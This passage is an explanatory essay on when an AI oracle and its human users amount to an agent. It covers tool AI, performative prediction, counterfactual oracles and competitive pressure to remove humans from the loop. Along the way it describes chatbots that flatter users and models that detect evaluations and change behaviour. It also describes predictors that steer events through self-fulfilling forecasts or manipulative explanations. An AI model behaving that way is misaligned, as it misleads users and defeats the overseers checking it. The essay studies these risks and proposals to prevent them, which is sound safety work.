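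The argument for the first view assumes that developers have built the oracle to specification. Scientist AI is still a design, and the 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing its data but not a finished method. Today's chatbots are trained differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers commonly reward a model for answers that human evaluators prefer, and therefore for the effect of those answers on a listener. Flattery is one familiar result. If a chatbot praises a plan to an owner who loves it and criticises the same plan to an owner who has doubts, its answers vary with the listener, and the example of the two owners no longer applies.

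A developer could check for this by posing as operators with different aims and asking the same question each time. This would catch crude cases, but it would be weaker evidence about a system that can recognise a test, and the 2026 paper cites research in which models recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal property is also hard to verify from outside.

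### An operator who always says yes

An oracle that meets its specification still leaves the problem of how people use its answers, which tends to be very predictable. Suppose a warehouse manager asks for the program that would make a robot clear the aisles fastest, then loads it into the robot without reading it. A truthful oracle's answer depends on what the program would do once loaded, because the question was about that, but not on whether the manager will load it. If the robot had weaker motors, the correct answer would be a different program. The answer therefore changes with its effects, as Kenton and colleagues' test for agency requires, although the oracle has no aim of its own.

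Drexler's safeguard makes no difference when the client follows all advice. An adviser optimised for overall results multiplies the gain from each plan by the chance that the client will follow it. If the client follows every plan, that chance is always 1, so the multiplication changes nothing. In the pie-shop example, both advisers would then recommend the £100 plan. The difference between the advisers matters most when the client is sceptical.

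Honesty still protects the manager in other ways. The oracle has no reason to make the manager more obedient, or to distort today's answer to get a more convenient question tomorrow. If the manager asks instead for a program that keeps the robot well away from people, the oracle will provide one. But a truthful answer to the question about speed can still be a program that knocks people over. Drexler recognised that avoiding manipulation does not rule out an option that meets the stated objective in a perverse way, so the client depends on the quality of the options and of the risk assessments that come with them.

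One reader of Karnofsky's argument made a similar objection in a few lines of mock code. The program receives the goal of peace on earth, finds the best action and, as a tool should, only displays it, as "Press Enter to achieve peace." Two years later, only crickets are left. Karnofsky could fairly reply that this program is not a tool by his definition, since it doesn't show the intermediate outcomes or the alternatives. A proper display would have included this outcome, and the user would have had to read it before pressing Enter.

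## The view that the person and the oracle together form an agent

The warehouse manager who loads every program unread adds almost nothing between the oracle's answer and the robot's movements. If the company replaced the manager with a cable from the oracle to the robot, the same programs would arrive and the robot would clear the aisles exactly as before. Most people would call the cabled system an agent. The system with the manager behaves the same way in every situation, so it is hard to see why it wouldn't be an agent too.

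The best argument for calling an obeyed oracle part of an agent is that the operator and the oracle together form a single system, and that system is the agent. The argument is weaker the more answers the operator might refuse to act on.

People often confuse this claim with the claims that the oracle is an agent by itself and that the human is no longer one. The cable example shows neither. The manager still makes decisions while on holiday, and the oracle may have no more goals concerning aisles than it had before. The distinction matters because if the oracle itself is an agent, its developers have to change the oracle, but if only the combined system is, changing how people use the oracle may be enough.

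### Showing a plan is also an action

Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and then displays it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the display step hides much of the problem. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rests on a search through billions of positions. Nobody could read them all, so a useful display has to leave nearly everything out, and the program needs some criterion for what to keep.

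In the comments he gave the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If a program has no information that she values the music, it may not list the loss among the plan's effects, and a program that tries to list every effect will never finish.

Yudkowsky therefore described the display step as a choice among "explanation-actions". The program predicts what the user would believe after each possible explanation and uses those predictions to select one. He considered several selection criteria and thought each could go badly wrong. If the program selects for accurate beliefs, it may produce a forecast that comes true because somebody believed it. In an example he took from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the oracle answers that death is certain and close.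 The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no expense. If the program selects for good results instead, it may give a false explanation that leads people to do what it scores as good. If it selects for happy users, it may persuade them to take drugs.

Karnofsky replied that a tool could print its plan by a fixed procedure that does not depend on how the reader will react, and answer questions about the plan's effects by a second fixed procedure. Google Maps already works roughly like this. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might build a very capable planner this way but expected it to be hard, because the planner's internal concepts might be nothing like human ones. He also suspected that talking sensibly requires predicting what the listener will understand.

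Today's chatbots look more like Yudkowsky's description. The same network writes both the plan and its explanation, and developers have trained it partly on which explanations people prefer. Scientist AI is an attempt to build something closer to what Karnofsky had in mind.

Yudkowsky also wanted whoever decides to build such an oracle to understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He wrote that he had thought about this a good deal but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

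If 10 plans in 1,000 are harmful and the operator spots nine of them, only one gets through. That success rate applies to plans selected without regard to the operator. If the machine ranks plans partly by whether the operator will approve them, the harmful plans that reach the operator will tend to be ones that look fine. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which a person can override a machine's decisions. A machine that optimises for the final result will generally do worse if it ignores the override, so its decisions come to depend on how the person uses the override.

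### Text as an action

Genewein and colleagues describe an oracle in a persistent world as an agent that acts by producing text. They add that it has less control and less bandwidth than an agent that acts directly, where bandwidth means how much an agent can do to the world in a given time.

The pie shop's oracle has about the lowest bandwidth possible, because each week's answer is either "raise" or "cut". *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a "low-bandwidth oracle" that can only choose from a limited set of answers believed to be safe. "Raise" and "cut" would presumably qualify. But 30 such answers can form about a billion (2³⁰) different sequences, and ten answers were enough to take the price from £2 to £3. Low bandwidth makes the combined system slower and each step easier to inspect, but the system can still produce large changes if the operator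 is patient.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that an oracle can have a reason to steer people even if its only goal is to make fewer prediction errors in future. It could make the world more predictable, or get users to ask questions with more predictable answers. This would make the oracle itself an agent. The argument applies when developers reward an oracle for accuracy in a world that its answers affect, and consequence-invariant training is designed to remove that reward.

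### Judging from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people use different strategies to predict how things will behave. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and asks what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance usually works much better for a person or a dog. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a curve.

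Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by a goal, with some allowance for mistakes. Starting from even odds, they calculate

P(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and *D* is the same average over the possible devices.

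One test of this calculation used a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the calculation gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent rather than a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent, because a device was unlikely to reach that balloon at all.

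A passer-by who sees only the price tag could make the same comparison for the pie shop. "The price goes up ten pence a week" and "the shop is after profit" both fit the first ten changes, but after the rival opens, the shop cuts its price six weeks in a row. If each description has a 10% chance of being wrong in any given week, the probability of those six cuts is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, if the shop is after profit, and 0.1⁶, or one in a million, if the price goes up every week.

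A third description, the oracle's own pricing rule, fits as well as the goal and is almost as short. Dennett considered a thermostat a borderline case for the same reason, because "it heats when the room is cold" is about as simple as "it tries to keep the room warm". The shop is probably a borderline case too.

With a more capable oracle, the intentional description becomes much more useful. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that selects moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Similarly, the best way to predict what a shop will do if it always obeys a brilliant oracle would be to assume that the shop is trying to get whatever its owner asked for.

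This only shows that calling the combined system an agent is useful. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that, on the intentional stance, there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. They also note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds.

### Changing what the actions do

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, a system is an agent if it would behave differently were the effects of its behaviour different, so the length of a description doesn't matter. The pie shop as a whole passes, as its price cuts showed. The oracle alone fails because it gives the same answer to the same record of prices and profits, however much the customers have changed.

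An owner who copies every answer also fails the test on prices, because if the oracle got stuck on £3, they would keep charging £3 even if the shop were empty. But the owner easily passes as a person, since they would probably stop selling pies if someone offered them £1,000 a week for the lease.

Whether the oracle passes the test depends on who keeps the record of past weeks. In the pie shop, the owner keeps it, so the oracle fails. If the developer moved the record into the oracle, as many chat services now do with past conversations, the owner would only have to change the tag and report the takings. The oracle together with its memory would then pass the test, even though the prices would stay the same.

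One of Kenton and colleagues' examples closely resembles an owner with an oracle. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward from each possible action and an "actor" uses the predictions to choose one. In the shop, the critic would forecast the profit at each price, such as £300 at £2.50, £320 at £3 and £300 at £3.50. Its penalty is the square of its error, so it loses 100 points if it forecasts £310 for a price that makes £320. The actor's score is the critic's forecast for the price it chooses. Together, the actor and critic choose £3, the price with the highest forecast, although neither is rewarded for profit itself.

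If an analyst treats the critic as the only agent, nothing in the system appears to have a reason to influence profit. Kenton and colleagues call this a modelling mistake, because the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence it. The incentive reappears when the analyst treats the actor and critic as a single agent. The example is good evidence for the combined-system view because it shows that an analyst who inspects an accurate adviser on its own can miss a goal that the adviser and its follower pursue together.

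In the same paper, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for finding agents also merges a human and a robot that share a goal, even when the robot has to learn what the human wants by watching. They treat this as an error because they built the example with two agents. Two people carrying a sofa also share a goal without becoming one person. If the procedure treats an owner and an oracle as one agent, that may be only because they are working towards the same goal.

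The result also depends on what the analyst measures. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure treats that decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. An accountant who records only a shop's prices and profits would therefore identify the price tag as a decision. An engineer who also records the oracle's answers at the same shop might instead identify the answer as the decision, with the price tag merely following from it.

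### Whose goal it is

If the combined system is an agent, it is still unclear whose goal it pursues. One way to find out is to change the owner's aim, then the oracle's criterion, and see which change affects the price.

Suppose a card-payment company gives the pie shop a free oracle that names a price outright, and the owner always charges that price. One version of the oracle finds the best price for whatever the owner asks about. The company has set the other version to maximise takings whatever the question, because the company earns 1% of them. The results before the rival opens are as follows.

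| Owner's aim | Oracle answers the question asked | Oracle always maximises takings |
|---|---|---|
| Most profit | £3: 160 pies, £320 profit | £2.50: 200 pies, £300 profit |
| Most people fed without a loss | £1: 320 pies, no profit | £2.50: 200 pies, £300 profit |

With the first oracle, the price depends on the owner's aim. With the second, the shop pursues the company's goal whatever the owner's aim, so the owner who wants profit loses £20 a week to earn the company an extra 20p.

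Both owners have a real aim and obey the oracle equally. Setting the aim therefore gives an owner control only if the oracle's criterion depends on that aim. Checking could restore some control, but it would work better for the owner who meant to make no profit, who will soon notice an extra £300 in the till. An owner who is making £300 when £320 was possible may never find out.

The company chose that criterion deliberately, but a criterion can also enter a system by accident. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, the system would choose content by the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not by actual clicks. But if developers build that model from past click data, the data reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. The system's choices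 will then adapt to how people can be influenced, even though nobody gave it that aim. Such a system is much closer to being an agent by itself than the pie shop's crude pricing rule is.

### A notebook, a board and a robot

Philosophers have discussed similar combinations, though their accounts don't all support the same claim. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto already believes the museum is at that address before he looks, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without question. He also wrote the information down himself after accepting it as true, though Clark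 and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary for it to count as a belief.

An obedient shop owner meets the first three conditions but not the last, since the oracle's answers are new to the owner. If the last condition isn't necessary, the oracle is part of the owner's mind. The two would then be one agent, but that agent would be the owner, just as Otto is still the agent when he relies on his notebook. So the extended mind fits the view that the person remains the agent at least as well as it fits the view that the person and the oracle together form one.

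Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argued that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. To be one, it needs some representation of how things are, some motivation to change them and the ability to act on both. Their argument relies on cases where a group's judgments differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors of a pie company agree that it should open a second shop only if demand is high enough and the rent is affordable.

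| | Is demand high enough? | Is the rent affordable? | Should we open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on the two conditions and follow the result, the company will decide to open the shop even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't.

A pie shop owner with an oracle is a bit like a very small company. The oracle supplies information about customers, and the owner supplies the motivation and changes the prices. Neither has everything an agent needs to set prices well, but together they do. The comparison is imperfect because List and Pettit expect a group agent to have procedures, such as a company's voting rule, that keep its judgments reasonably consistent, whereas the shop owner can lose interest and stop asking the oracle questions.

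In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List treated companies and some AI systems as non-human agents that raise similar questions about responsibility. He suggested that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone has taken on the liability.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepted that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argued that they exercise it in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage their work. He concluded that those people therefore remain largely responsible. His account fits an owner who reads the answers and sometimes overrules them better than it fits the warehouse manager, who starts the work but supervises very little of it.

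### Speaking a chatbot's words

Psychologists have built a version of the combined system in which the human contributes only a body and a voice. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, call it an "echoborg". A person with a hidden earpiece sits opposite a stranger and repeats a chatbot's words almost at once.

The method adapts one that the psychologist Stanley Milgram tried with two humans. Milgram fed lines to 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Gillespie and Corti point out in *The Body That Speaks* (2016) that people often speak words that are not entirely their own, as newsreaders and politicians do. Unlike a script, a chatbot can respond to what the other person says.

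Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments of ten-minute conversations at the London School of Economics. They compared a chatbot whose replies appeared as text with one whose replies a trained graduate student spoke aloud. In the second and third experiments, the participants talked normally, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into the chatbot. Replies took about five seconds on average in the conversations they timed.

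| What participants knew | What the researchers counted | Text on a screen | Person speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Picked out the human correctly | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Partner was passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to | Thought the partner was pretending | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

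In the first experiment, the body did not significantly help the chatbot pass as human, although its average score for seeming human rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10. In the second, most people who met the student decided the words were her own, even though the researchers had told them she might be speaking a chatbot's words.

The third experiment is the closest to ordinary life, because the participants expected a conversation with another volunteer. Few of those who met the student suspected a machine, but 15 of the 20 thought she was acting or following a script. They rated their comfort at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the people who read the replies on a screen.

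The samples were small, and each experiment used only one or two speakers. The experiments also measured how people assign authorship, not who the author was. Still, the results suggest that people tend to credit words to the person who says them, even when that person chose none of them. A customer who dislikes the price of a pie will probably blame the owner in the same way. Seeing a human in charge is therefore poor evidence that the human made the decision.

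The speakers were still agents in general, since they had agreed to take part and could have taken out the earpiece if they heard something alarming. But for ten minutes at a time, they made almost none of the choices about what to say. The chatbots in these experiments, Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, made odd remarks that gave people a reason to suspect something. A current language model would make far fewer such remarks.

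## The view that a forecast can steer events through its readers

The warehouse manager and the speakers with earpieces became part of a combined system by following a machine's instructions on what to do or say. A forecast can change what happens without giving any instructions, because people act on what they expect.

Suppose the pie-shop owner asks how many pies the shop will sell on Saturday, then bakes that many. If 200 people want a pie and the forecast is 150, the shop sells 150 and the forecast is right. A forecast of 100 would have been right too. The owner only wanted to know what would happen, but the forecast determined sales because the owner baked to match it.

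Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), a forecast that a disease will spread prompts drastic public health measures, which work and make the forecast look wrong.

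Heitzig (2026) reports in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that scholars were already debating in the 1920s whether anyone could correctly predict social events in public, given that people would react to the prediction. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that a correct public prediction exists if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast, though there may be more than one.

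### A bank run with three correct forecasts

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money.

In a simple example, the newspaper announces the chance of a bank run. If the announced chance is below 40%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it is above 60%, they panic and the real chance is 97%. Between 40% and 60%, the real chance rises in a straight line from 5% to 97%.

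Let *f*(*p*) be the real chance of a run after the newspaper announces *p*. A forecast is still correct after people have read it if

*p* = *f*(*p*)

A value of *p* that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. One fixed point is 5%, because announcing 5% keeps people calm, and another is 97%. For *p* between 40% and 60%, *f*(*p*) = 0.05 + 4.6(*p* − 0.4), which equals *p* when 3.6*p* = 1.79, so the third fixed point is about 49.7%.

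Developers often score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the outcome. A lower loss is better. A forecast of 97% loses 0.030 if there is a run and 3.507 if there isn't, so its expected loss is 0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 3.507, or about 0.135.

| Announced chance | Real chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.199 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.399 |
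| 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 97% | 0.382 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.135 |

The best-scoring forecast is 97%, so a predictor that picks its answer by expected score will announce the run and thereby cause it.

### How a predictor could end up announcing the run

A predictor that seeks high scores through its influence announces the run only because panicking depositors are slightly more predictable than calm ones, not because it is hostile to the bank. If the real chance of a run were 2% after a reassuring forecast and 90% after an alarming one, the expected losses would be 0.098 and 0.325, and it would announce calm instead. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are two possible outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest, under any scoring rule that would reward honesty if forecasts had no influence.

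Such a predictor may not even be accurate. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The only fixed point is 75%. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183, compared with 0.188), although the real chance is then only 77%. Overstating the chance makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds to it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. The bank is an exception because its depositors react the same way to every forecast above 60%.

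An honest predictor could also announce the run. Suppose it ignores its score and reports only a number that will still be correct once people have read it. That rules out 30% but allows 5%, 49.7% and 97%. Heitzig considers the choice among these the real danger, since a capable system could learn to use whatever rule it has for choosing.

A predictor can also reach 97% without choosing anything, if its developers train it on data that its own answers have shaped. Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts runs at many similar banks, and its developers retrain it to match how often runs occurred. If the first forecast is 45%, runs occur at 28% of the banks, so the next forecast is 28%. That calms depositors, and the next forecast is 5%. If the first forecast is 55%, the next two are 74% and 97%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that retraining would leave unchanged "performatively stable". Here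 the first forecast determines which stable model the retraining reaches.

Retraining can also go wrong in the pie shop. Suppose 180 people want a pie on half of all Saturdays and 220 on the other half. The owner bakes 200, as forecast, and sells 180 or 200, an average of 190. A predictor of average sales will then forecast 190, so the owner bakes 190 and sells an average of 185. The forecast keeps falling towards 180 because the sales record leaves out the customers who went home without a pie.

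In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company is building a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that once everyone uses it, its answers will shape events. Its makers train it only to predict accurately. If it forecasts that a share price will fall, and the price falls because investors read the forecast, the forecast counts as accurate and training strengthens whatever produced it. The machine could therefore learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts without anyone intending it.

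Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, that this would not happen by default, because a machine whose model of the world doesn't include itself would not take into account the effects of its forecasts. He offered $100 for a clear explanation of how things could go wrong anyway. The pie forecast illustrates the title of his next post in the series, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, because it needs only an average of past sales.

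### Removing the reward for influence

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to find such incentives before anyone builds a system. An influence diagram has one kind of node for the system's decision, another for its reward and a third for everything else, with arrows showing what causes what. For a system that makes a single decision, the analyst removes any information that is useless for the decision, then checks whether a path of arrows runs from a given node to the reward. If one does, the system may have a reason to influence that node.

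In the diagram for a question-answering system, the answer affects the world through the people who read it, and the world affects the reward by determining whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has a reason to influence the world and a way to do it. The diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether a particular system will act on it.

Whether a forecaster has an incentive to steer events depends on how it is trained. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system trained on correct answers that its own outputs never affected. After release, the system behaves as if its outputs still had no effect. But if developers train a share-price forecaster on prices recorded after traders have read its forecasts, those forecasts can affect its reward by influencing the traders.

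The counterfactual oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke prevents an answer from earning reward by influencing its readers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. People read the other answers, but the oracle gets no reward for them. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

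The drawback is that the answers people read can be wrong. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, where the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast, the oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. By their formula, the published forecasts are too low by 3.75 on average. If a company would make 6 when nobody saw the forecast, a published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

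The design also limits what people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden, or there is no result to score the answer against. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which they had read the second oracle's answer.

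Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question is the wrong one. Anyone who asks it knows they will read the answer, so the answer describes a situation they will not be in. If a bank has a 45% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, the counterfactual answer is 45%, but publishing that forecast would reduce the chance to 28%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers, does little to protect the bank. Suppose it can answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether there will be a run, and that these answers have the same effects as forecasts of 97% and 5%. "Yes" would be right 97% of the time and "no" 95% of the time, so an oracle rewarded for being right says "yes". The short list can stop an oracle from sending a long, manipulative message, but in this case the word "yes" is enough to make a run likely.

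Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised this problem and recommended questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The bank question fails this test if a run is unlikely without a forecast, because the best answer would be "no" if nobody heard it but "yes" if everyone did.

Developers could also change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the real chance as developers like. But the rule has to penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which could make a trained system less accurate where the penalties are small. The rule would also still favour some fixed points over others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

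### Taking the choice away from the predictor

Scientist AI treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, meaning an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. "What is the chance of a run?" has three self-consistent answers, but "What would the chance be if the newspaper announced 30%?" has only one, 5%. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor answer the second kind of question. The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after being announced. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, that rule would select 5%.

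Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose officials act only when the forecast chance of an epidemic is above 50%, and their action cuts the chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, because officials don't act and the chance stays at 80%. Any higher forecast is too high, because they act and the chance falls to 10%. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold choose a forecast that makes the gap between the forecast and the resulting chance about as small as possible. Here that forecast is 50%, which is 30 percentage points too low.

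The Scaffold's rule is easy to accept for the bank because hardly anyone wants a run. Agreeing on a rule would be much harder for an election in which a forecast of either 40% or 60% for the same candidate would come true if published, because whoever wrote the rule would help decide the election. The approach also requires good estimates of how people would react to unpublished forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and adding the results to the training data.

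In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would become accurate if announced, so an oracle that reports only one of them is making a decision about her company that she never asked it to make. Heitzig's set-valued oracle is meant to avoid this by reporting a set of probabilities.

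The reported set must satisfy two conditions. If readers narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting chance must still be in the set. Every value in the set must also result from readers acting on some part of it in this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest set meeting both conditions always exists, and the oracle reports it.

When answers must be ranges, the range often runs from the chance if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point reached by repeatedly announcing the current estimate and updating it. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the real chance, the real chance never jumps as the forecast changes, and a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause. If the bank's chance of a run without a forecast were 20%, the oracle would report 5% to 20%.

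This makes the answer depend heavily on the starting chance. At 49%, the oracle would report 5% to 49%, but at 50% it would report 50% to 97%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but in the bank case it would report 5% to 97%, a range that would give depositors almost no information.

A vague answer can itself affect the outcome. In Heitzig's worked example of the start-up, uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome towards 40%, the chance if the oracle gives no answer. If the answer need not be a range, the smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, even though either forecast would have come true.

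People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so Heitzig is not trying to stop forecasts from influencing them. If his proposal works, the oracle will be unable to choose between outcomes, but its answer will still help determine which one happens.

### What the reader contributes

Each depositor wants to keep their savings, and reading that a run is 97% likely gives them a good reason to withdraw. They are making their own decisions rather than obeying the forecast. The newspaper asked for a probability, and nobody asked for a plan. The forecast can steer events as long as its readers respond predictably, whether there is one reader, as in the pie shop, or thousands.

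This view weakens the argument that a truthful oracle's answer should be the same whatever the listener plans to do. The argument works when the question is which direction raises profit, because the answer is a fact about customers. But a correct forecast of a bank run must account for how its readers will react, so an honest oracle may need to give different forecasts to calm and nervous depositors.

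A predictor that steers events is not necessarily an agent. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a predictor that chooses forecasts for their expected scores probably is one, because it would forecast calm if calm depositors became more predictable than panicking ones. The retrained predictor is a weaker candidate. If it starts at 45%, it ends at 5%, even though 97% would have scored better, so it is hard to describe it as pursuing a high score.

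Checking the forecast against the outcome is a poor defence in either case. If there are bank runs in 97 of 100 towns, a forecast of 97% looks excellent. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes while making forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from what really happens. People often distrust self-fulfilling prophecies, even though it is hard to fault a prediction that came true. King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that this distrust is justified. The pie-shop owner has a better check than the depositors, because counting the customers who leave without a pie would show that the forecast was too low.

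The newspaper's editor could also refuse to print the forecast. This works best if readers don't know there was one. Heitzig's method treats a refusal to answer as something people also react to, and depositors who are used to a weekly forecast may take its absence as bad news.

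## The view that competition removes the person from the loop

An editor who reads each forecast before printing it can hold back one that would cause a bank run. But a rival newspaper whose software releases forecasts automatically will publish first, and depositors may read that forecast instead. On the fourth view, such competition will remove people from the loop. The safety of a person working with an oracle would then matter less, because few people would keep using AI that way.

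The essayist Gwern argued for this view in detail in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Karnofsky and others who hoped to keep AI in the role of a tool. Part of the argument is economic. People who ask a route app for directions mostly want to arrive, and many would prefer a car that drove itself. Gwern therefore expects buyers to choose AI that acts over AI that advises, unless the AI that acts is considerably worse. Gwern also argues that AI that acts will learn more, and so will end up giving better advice too.

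### Nine minutes of human time

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on how much a process can speed up when only one part of it gets faster. Suppose each round of a loop takes 1 minute of machine time and 9 minutes for a person to read the answer, act on it and type in the result. An infinitely fast machine would cut the round from 10 minutes to 9, so the loop would complete 11% more rounds in the same time. Gwern gives 10% for this case, which is the fall in time per round, not the rise in output. Removing the person instead would cut the round to 1 minute, and the loop would run ten times as fast.

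The gain from removing the person grows as the machine improves, even if the person works as well as ever.

| Machine's time per round | Round with a person | Speed without the person |
|---|---|---|
| 81 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times as fast |
| 9 minutes | 18 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 10 times |
| 6 seconds | 9 minutes 6 seconds | 91 times |

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, even a program that takes no time can only double the firm's speed. A firm can't keep many people in such a loop and stay profitable, so when a program goes wrong, the staff may not work out why until the losses are large. This happened to Knight Capital in 2012, when it lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

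The speed argument is much weaker when the loop has to wait for something other than the person. If the pie-shop owner spends ten minutes a week on prices, removing the owner speeds up the loop by only about 0.1%, because the loop spends the rest of the week waiting to see how customers react. The owner might still use software to save the ten minutes, but no rival would gain much of a lead by doing so first. Programming is closer to trading, since a test of new code can return a result in seconds.

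A person can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each side is a human working with a chess program. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the playing, but still contributed a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, wins came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now mostly prepare their program's openings before the game.

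The players' choices stopped helping because the programs had improved. A doctor's or engineer's choices among a machine's suggestions could stop helping for the same reason. But chess suits machines unusually well, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the program has complete information about the board. The pie shop's owner, by contrast, could see roadworks outside the shop that the oracle had no information about.

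### Learning by acting

A tool that answers from a fixed set of data can't choose what to find out next. Suppose a customer will buy a pie at any price up to some limit between £0 and £10, and a program has to find that limit to the nearest penny. If the program can choose which prices to try, it can start at £5, move to £2.50 or £7.50 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten answers are enough, because 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000. If it has only a record of the customer's responses to randomly chosen prices, it will need roughly a thousand entries. Gwern cites theoretical results that show the same pattern.

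The Go program AlphaGo is Gwern's best-known example. Its networks first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. AlphaGo then played against itself and tried positions that had never appeared in a human game, which raised it from professional level to well beyond any human.

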